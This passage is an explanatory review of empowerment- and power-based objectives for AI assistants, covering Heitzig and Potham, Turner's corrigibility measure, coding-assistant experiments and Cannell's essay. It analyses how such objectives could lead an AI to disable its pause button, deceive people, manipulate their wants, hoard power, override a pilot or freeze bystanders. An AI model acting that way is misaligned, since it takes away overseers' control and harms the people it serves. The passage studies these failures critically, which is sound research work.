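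The 2026 paper proves a more general result for one perfectly rational person who thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out. If the AI can bind itself, it can do no better than to commit at the start to the plan it would otherwise have followed. In practice, a full plan would be too complicated to explain, so the AI would have to decide what to promise.

The AI also limits how many options it offers. If a person chooses the right one of k options with probability e^b ÷ (e^b + k − 1), where b measures how rational she is, the best number of options is about (e^b − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), or about six when b = 2 and ζ = 2. With a menu of six dishes, she finds the right one about 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. She would have 0.63 bits with a menu of two and 0.65 with a menu of twenty.

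In another example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and γ = 0.99. If the AI acts on her first order, her capability for either goal is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers don't match, her capability rises to 0.964. Asking her to confirm twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the AI asks only once. The 2025 paper concluded that the AI would ask twice, but its formula left out the time taken by the final, successful round.

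When the AI divides money between two people, it usually gives them equal amounts. It does so whenever each person's power rises in proportion to the money or more slowly. If power rose with the square of the money, the AI could give everything to one of them.

The 2025 paper also reports a small simulation in which a human was stuck behind a locked door in a grid and a robot could fetch the key. The robot treated every open square as a place the human might want to reach, and it received no reward for helping the human reach their actual goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without information about what the person wants. But opening the door helped with many possible goals and harmed nobody. The simulation also had only one human, so it didn't test the aversion to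 inequality.

From these examples, Heitzig and Potham predict that the AI would develop the sub-goals of following instructions, respecting norms, removing obstacles, communicating clearly, hesitating before irreversible actions, sharing resources fairly and protecting its own existence. They also expect it to teach people useful skills and settle conflicts fairly, but they base this expectation on intuition.

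### What changed between the papers

The 2026 paper adds most of the axioms and proofs, and a separate parameter for risk. It drops the assumption that people expect the AI's worst permitted action, and allows any model of how people behave under each goal. It has no learning experiment like the one with the locked door, and leaves methods for large, realistic settings to a later paper.

The 2026 paper adds a requirement that, at every moment, each person has already reached at least one possible goal, which prevents anyone's power from being negative. For Ana and Ben, this adds 1 to each person's sum of squared capabilities. Attending to Ana then gives a shortfall of 1/3 + 1/1.5 = 1, and dividing attention gives 2/1.98 = 1.01, so the assistant would slightly favour attending to Ana. If its designers raised ξ to 2, it would favour dividing attention again. A designer who chose ξ by studying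 examples from one version therefore couldn't safely reuse that value in the other.

### Modelling goals people don't have

To calculate Ana's power, the AI must know how she would act if she wanted chili, even if she never does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) acknowledges this limitation and adds that records of past behaviour can't supply this knowledge. Suppose the AI predicts that Ana would always ask for chili if she wanted it, but she would actually be too shy to ask half the time. The AI would calculate her power as 1 bit, when it is only log₂(1 + ¼), or about 0.32 bits. Her behaviour would never reveal the error, because she always wants pizza.

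Underestimating people also causes problems. If the AI believed that b was 1 when it was really 2, it would cut Ana's menu from six dishes to two. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but false models of the world and of people, which would amount to "wishful thinking". Their main defence is that learning people's actual goals is harder, because those goals change and the same behaviour can fit different goals. They expect general statistics about human goals to be mostly enough, without data on each person's goals.

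The list of goals is another weak point. Suppose it contains a hundred kinds of pizza and one kind of chili. An assistant that serves any pizza on request but refuses to cook chili gives Ana log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of power. Agreeing to cook chili would add only 0.014 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that an AI maximising this kind of power can exploit the choice of its own goal list, but they leave the details and a proposed repair to another manuscript. Heitzig and Potham consider making every state of the world a goal so that nobody has to write a list, but the result would then depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

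### Dangerous abilities and the AI's own power

This AI would be reluctant to hand out weapons, even though an ability to do harm is still an ability. Heitzig and Potham tested this with the example of a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it destroys almost all her others. If she can otherwise reach 100 goals and the AI values the future highly (γᵣ = 0.99), it gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million at each step. The AI would be even more reluctant to give her the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality. The same reasoning could make it withhold a risky operation or a motorcycle from someone who understands the danger and wants it anyway.

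The formula doesn't penalise the AI's own power. In another example, the AI opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control part of the world. It gives people the switches whose labels they can read, which are fewer than half, and keeps the rest, because handing over switches people can't use would delay opening the next box. It ends up with more power than the people it serves. If it had to flip its own switches to unlock the next box, it would do that too. Heitzig and Potham reply that it's debatable whether this is a problem when human power is also growing. Pettit would say it is, because the AI could use those switches against people if its goals changed.

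The AI also has reasons both for and against letting people switch it off. A working pause button gives people another option, but pausing the AI takes away its help. Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with its help and 90 without. The AI leaves the pause button working if it expects her to use it in less than about one step in eleven. Destroying the AI would take away its help permanently, so it disables a button that would do this unless she is very unlikely to press it. The 2026 paper describes the 100 and 90 as amounts of power, which it measures in bits, but its proof treats them as numbers of goals. If the difference were ten bits, she could reach about a thousand times as many goals with the AI's help as without it. With ξ = η = 1, the AI would then disable the pause button if it expected her to use it in more than about one step in a thousand.

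So the more useful the AI becomes, the less it lets people pause it. Heitzig and Potham describe the AI as corrigible because it asks for confirmation, but an AI that disables its own off switch fails Carey and Everitt's obedience condition.

An AI with this objective may also deceive people. In one example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal 75% of the time. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds a third of the time and the other always succeeds. If neither does, each succeeds one time in six. When they predict each other correctly, one cooperates and the other doesn't, for a shortfall of 1 + 9 = 10. If the AI convinces each of them that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and the shortfall falls to about 3.6. Heitzig and Potham think the better result might justify the deception. They also suggest a penalty for differences between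 what people believe about each other and what the AI's model predicts.

### Serving what people actually want

People often give up power to get something they want. If Ana spends her savings on a feast, for example, she can afford fewer things afterwards. The formula counts her lost options but not her enjoyment, so the AI has a reason to discourage her from buying the feast.

The AI may also have no reason to serve the dish a person ordered. Suppose Ana has ordered chili, and both pizza and chili are ready. The AI scores its actions by how much power people will have afterwards, and Ana will have the same power whichever dish she eats. The AI therefore has no reason to serve the chili unless it has already committed to doing so. In the example about confirming orders, it obeys because of an earlier commitment. The papers represent a commitment by removing every other action from the AI's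 list, so a real system would need something that prevents it from breaking a commitment. The robot with the key didn't face this problem because the door stays unlocked after the robot unlocks it.

Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an AI can be both useful and safe without knowing anyone's actual goals, but they also describe two compromises. In the first, the AI learns what people probably want and gives those goals more weight. Like the persuader, it could then gain by changing what people want. If it became sure that Ana wanted pizza, chili would count for almost nothing, so it could raise its score by talking her into wanting whatever was easiest to provide. In the second, the AI has an ordinary job, such as learning and serving Ana's wishes, but is forbidden from taking any action that it expects to reduce total human power in the long run. It would then have a direct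 reason to bring her the chili, but the limit on total power wouldn't by itself stop it from changing what she wants.

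## Empowerment: influence measured as information

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry into later states of the world. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's formula, this older measure requires neither a list of possible goals nor a model of how Ana would pursue each one.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment as a goal that would suit almost any animal or robot. Chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and Othello players seek positions that leave them many moves. They all keep their options open before they know which ones they will need.

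The mathematics comes from communication theory, which treats a telephone line as a channel from a speaker to a listener. Here the channel runs from a person's action A to a later state S. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits someone would learn about A by seeing S. It depends partly on how often the person takes each action, so empowerment uses whichever frequencies make it largest. This maximum is the channel's capacity:

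empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

A can also be a sequence of several actions, with S the state after the last one.

Suppose Ana chooses her request by tossing a fair coin. With the obedient assistant, anyone who sees her meal learns what she asked for, which is 1 bit of information. No other way of choosing conveys more, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant mishears 10% of her orders and serves the other dish, someone who sees chili can be only 90% sure that she asked for it. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

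| Assistant, on an evening when Ana wants pizza | Chance of chili if she asks for chili | Chance of chili if she asks for pizza | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Mishears 10% of orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind-reader | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuader | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Contrary (always serves the other dish) | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |

The maximum matters because people are predictable. If Ana orders pizza every night, an observer learns nothing from her meal, so the mutual information is zero. Her empowerment is still 1 bit because it depends on the requests she could make.

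Taking the maximum also makes the measure causal. In the household where the assistant cooked according to the weather, Ana's requests and meals shared 0.53 bits of information, although her requests had no effect. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information is the same in both directions, whereas capacity assumes complete control over the signal. In their causal diagram, nothing else in the system influences the agent's actions, and they describe such an agent as having "free will". Empowerment therefore uses the same probabilities as our earlier measure of influence, P(M = chili | do(S = chili)) and P(M = chili | do(S = pizza)). These are equal in that household, so Ana's empowerment there is zero.

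Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on an agent in an endless grid, which can move to any of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits by blocking some routes. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then decide where the box ends up. But if the agent can't see the box, being able to push it adds nothing, because S is measured at the agent's own sensors. Later researchers often use the state of the world instead. This prevents an agent from scoring highly just because it is in front of a mirror, where every movement changes what it sees, a loophole described by Jacob Cannell (2022) in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*.

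### What the number leaves out

Empowerment depends only on what would follow from each action Ana could take, not on why she chooses one or whether she likes the result. She therefore has no empowerment with the mind-reader, even though she always gets the meal she wants, and one bit with the persuader, even though it caused her to want the meal she chooses.

The contrary assistant also gives her a full bit. If she knows how it works, she can get the dish she wants by asking for the other one. Otherwise, she never gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for the information that outcomes carry about a person's goals. The amount of information can stay the same even if someone rearranges which goal leads to which outcome so that the person never reaches any goal.

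They also show that empowerment can reward useless control. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant lets her reach any of the goals but locks seven switches that have nothing to do with them. A second assistant unlocks the switches but blocks all four goals. The first gives her 3.7 bits of empowerment and the second gives her 9, because she can flip the switches in many different orders. An AI that maximised her empowerment would therefore unlock the switches and block her goals.

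In the other direction, if Ana would succeed 90% of the time whichever of two dishes she pursued, she must have at least 0.53 bits of empowerment, provided that her goals affect dinner only through her actions. The mind-reader breaks this condition. The assistant that mishears her provides exactly that minimum. An assistant that gets 90% of orders right and burns the rest provides 0.9 bits, because a burnt dinner is never mistaken for the other dish. Ana gets the dish she ordered equally often with either assistant, so the extra 0.37 bits do not help her get it.

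It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, leaving out useless switches and scrambled outcomes. Empowerment and a goal-based measure of power ranked about 79% of pairs of situations the same way, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. Heitzig and Potham add that empowerment doesn't account for people's mistakes or combine the interests of several people.

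Empowerment may also conflict with learning. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports a talk in which Abel used the same mathematics as for empowerment to define plasticity, which is how much the world influences an agent, and proved that no agent can maximise both. Ana needs some plasticity to benefit from a warning about contaminated chilies, so an AI that maximised her empowerment might leave her less able to learn from anyone.

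### The power to change the AI

Alex Turner, who proposed non-obstruction, used channel capacity to measure one aspect of corrigibility. He asked how far a person can change the AI's policy, its full rule for what to do in every situation:

policy-modification corrigibility = the maximum of I(the human's policy now; the AI's policy at a later time)

The calculation takes the current state and the AI's current policy as given. The maximum covers only policies the person is mentally capable of following, so a person who understands the AI better can have a higher score.

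Suppose a settings menu lets Ana make her assistant obedient, mind-reading, fixed or persuading. The assistant's corrigibility is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the menu offers only "obedient" and "fixed", it is 1 bit. It is zero if the assistant disables the menu or always manipulates her into choosing "fixed", because her original intention then makes no difference. If the manipulation works half the time with the two-option menu, corrigibility is 0.32 bits.

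Turner compares policies because the actions of an AI that copied Ana's every movement would depend entirely on hers, even if she had no way to stop it copying her. Varying her policy also catches some manipulation that varying her final request would miss, because we make the change before the assistant talks with her. However, Turner says ordinary persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the person could have decided to ignore it. An assistant that persuaded nearly everyone could therefore score as highly as one that persuaded nobody, as long as people could resist.

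In his main example, a human and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue, and the AI can disable the terminal the human uses to reprogram it. For almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room, the AI's best policy is to force one colour whatever the human does, which gives it the lowest possible corrigibility. So designers can't expect corrigibility to appear unless they aim for it.

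Having an AI maximise this measure directly would also be dangerous. The AI could get the highest possible score by always installing the opposite of what Ana selected, or by killing her just before installing exactly what she selected. It could also add about 10 bits by offering her a menu of a thousand greetings, five times as much as the choice between four kinds of assistant. Turner considered the measure useful for analysis but "definitely not safe" for a smart AI to optimise.

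### Training assistants to empower people

Designers of assistants liked empowerment because it doesn't require guessing what someone wants, which is hard when there are many possible goals or when the list of candidates leaves out the real one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added the person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow for an assistant working in real time, so the paper used a substitute that was faster to compute. In a user study, the assistant helped people control a simulated vehicle that is hard to steer.

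A commenter on Cannell's essay quotes the paper's finding that when empowerment was weighted too heavily, a copilot for a simulated moon lander tended to "override the pilot and focus only on hovering in the air". Hovering kept empowerment high because the craft could still go in many directions, which it couldn't do after landing. Only the ordinary reward gave the copilot a reason to help the pilot land.

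*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to more complex settings, using *effective* empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when the person behaves as they normally would. A neural network can learn to estimate this from examples, because the estimate doesn't require a search for the most informative way to behave.

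This shortcut drops the maximum, so it no longer covers choices people don't make. If Ana orders chili on one evening in a hundred, the obedient assistant gives her only 0.08 bits of effective empowerment. If she always orders pizza, it gives her none, the same as the fixed assistant. An AI could also raise her score to 1 bit by making her tastes random, which is the problem that led Harms to use a fixed distribution of values.

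### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then make decisions that the programmer wanted to make, so the programmer has to find and delete the mistakes.

Their method, called Empower, never calculates what effect the programmer's choices have. It relies on the fact that the information a piece of text carries into the future can't exceed its unpredictability. If anyone could have guessed the next line, a programmer loses little control by letting the assistant write it. To build the training data, they cut a finished program at a random point and looked for the largest number of tokens i (words or parts of words) for which

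−log₂ P(the next i tokens, given the program so far) < η

where a language model estimates P and the researchers choose the threshold η. They then trained the assistant to write those tokens and stop. With η = 0.32, a completion qualifies if the model gives the whole of it a probability above about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the first three together have a probability of 0.91 and all four have 0.55, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

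The bound shows that predictable text can't carry much influence, but unpredictable text may not carry much either. For example, it may be hard to guess whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "result", but the program will run the same way with either name. So the method identifies work that an assistant can take over with little loss of the person's influence, but it doesn't show that the remaining decisions matter.

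Ellis and colleagues trained three small models on another language model's solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions. In the first tests, language models simulated the programmer, who at each turn accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added some code. The table shows how many of 554 new problems each pair of programmer and assistant solved. The comparison assistants were the untrained model, with or without a limit on length, and models trained on completions of fixed or random length.

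| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first every time, though its two-point lead with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B could be due to chance. The comparison with fixed lengths is the most informative because it suggests that stopping at the right place helps more than just stopping early. The results don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show whether any of the assistants was better than none.

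Eighteen people then tried two versions of the Llama assistant without knowing which was which. One used Empower with a much looser threshold (η = 4), and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen said they would rather use the Empower version. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted about a quarter fewer characters per accepted suggestion. It also made fewer suggestions (208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less, and the study can't rule this out because it didn't include an equally brief assistant without Empower.

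Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to agents that act for a person whenever that person's next action is predictable. Ana orders pizza on 99 evenings out of 100, so such an agent would order it for her. That is convenient if the agent asks her before ordering, as the coding assistant in effect did by letting programmers reject its suggestions. If it didn't ask, she would lose her most predictable choices first.

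Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that companies could monitor deployed assistants using logs of each user's goal and whether they reached it. If users succeed much more often than chance would explain, their goals must be affecting the outcomes. With two equally likely dishes, a 90% success rate again corresponds to at least 0.53 bits. But if every user happened to want pizza, the fixed assistant would have a perfect record. The mind-reader would have one too, so the logs can't show whether people's actions affect the outcomes.

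### Empowering one person at another's expense

Suppose Ana's assistant hides the last chilies from her brother Ben in case she wants them. Ana keeps her 1 bit of empowerment, while Ben's falls from 1 bit to zero because he can now have only pizza. The assistant gains by keeping the option open for Ana, even if she never wants the chilies.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, looked for this effect in small simulated worlds. Each was a grid of 25 squares with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to help with the user's inferred goal. Neither kind received any reward for the bystander's empowerment.

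Empowerment here is the information that a person's next move, picked at random, gives about their position three steps later, with everyone moving at random in the meantime. A bystander counted as disempowered if their total empowerment over an episode was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

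| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant with the 96% figure froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

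The other figures are harder to interpret because this definition counts any fall in a bystander's empowerment, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help bystanders as to hurt them would therefore disempower them in about half the layouts. The individual cases are more convincing. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there, and neither assistant had any incentive to harm anyone.

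One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where an ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached their goals less often. This approach also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, and someone has to decide how much each person counts. Heitzig and Potham's aversion to inequality is one way to decide that.

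### Cannell's case for empowerment

Cannell argues that a safe AI can empower us instead of relying on a detailed model of human values. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to seek the same things first, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. People usually cite this as a danger, because a selfish AI would seek those things for itself. Cannell proposes building an AI that seeks them for other people. A capable AI will need a model of itself and of others anyway, so the difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one could be as small as whose empowerment it calculates.

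In a reply to a commenter, Cannell put the claim as an approximation. Let V(wₜ) be how good the world is at time t by a person's real values, and P(wₜ) how much power the person has then. Each later step counts β times as much as the one before. As β approaches 1,

the plan that maximises the sum of βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ the plan that maximises the sum of βᵗ V(wₜ)

If this is right, an AI that plans far enough ahead can serve people's values without knowing them. Cannell cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant rewarded for increasing another agent's choices opened a door for it and got out of its way. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent's path to keep it out of a tunnel where it would have had fewer choices.

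The approximation is plausible for the start of a long plan, when nearly anyone would do well to save and learn, but less so for the whole plan, because people save in order to spend. One of several commenters who raised this complained that the AI would want people to accumulate resources and never use them. Another gave the example of protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, giving up options for something they care about. Cannell accepted that a long-term planner favours saving, and suggested using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is why the title says "almost". Cannell added that some apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of power for another, as when an expensive trip provides a story to tell friends.

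That compromise leaves open what the power is eventually for. Cannell argues that the values least connected to power are the most likely to drift, so fixing them in an AI now could be disastrous. A commenter objected that whether the distant future is worth having depends on those same values. Cannell replied that evolution had produced all our complex values by optimising only for reproductive success, and expected cultural and technological evolution to go on to produce a varied posthuman society. Cannell also accepted that an AI devoted to one person's empowerment would never want that person to choose to die, even after centuries of life, and argued that the same would be true of any fully aligned AI.

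Cannell raised another problem with capacity in the essay. Some string of characters that Ana could type tonight would give her control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. She has no way of finding it, but a naive calculation would treat the money as within her reach. Cannell's solution is to count only actions that a person could realistically work out, much as Turner counted only policies that a person could follow. Cannell argued that any powerful AI would have to solve such problems to calculate its own empowerment, so they are not a special objection to an altruistic AI.

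In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes took this last argument as Cannell's answer to the manipulation problem. On his reading, the AI would learn what it means not to be manipulated itself and then apply that understanding to people. Byrnes doubted that this would work. An AI that wants paperclips will protect that goal because losing it would mean fewer paperclips. People mostly don't know what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation, they are expressing a preference about how they find out. The paperclip AI already knows what it wants, so protecting its own goal would teach it little about why people object to manipulation.

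Cannell replied that the passage concerned only the technical definition of empowerment, and conceded the larger point: "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated". An AI might find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential. Cannell compared this to the choices parents make about their children, and said that every approach to alignment faces the same trade-off. Other approaches do face it, but they don't all give the AI the same incentives. A path-specific objective gives an AI no credit for changing what someone wants, whereas an AI that maximises empowerment gets credit whenever the change leaves the person with more options.
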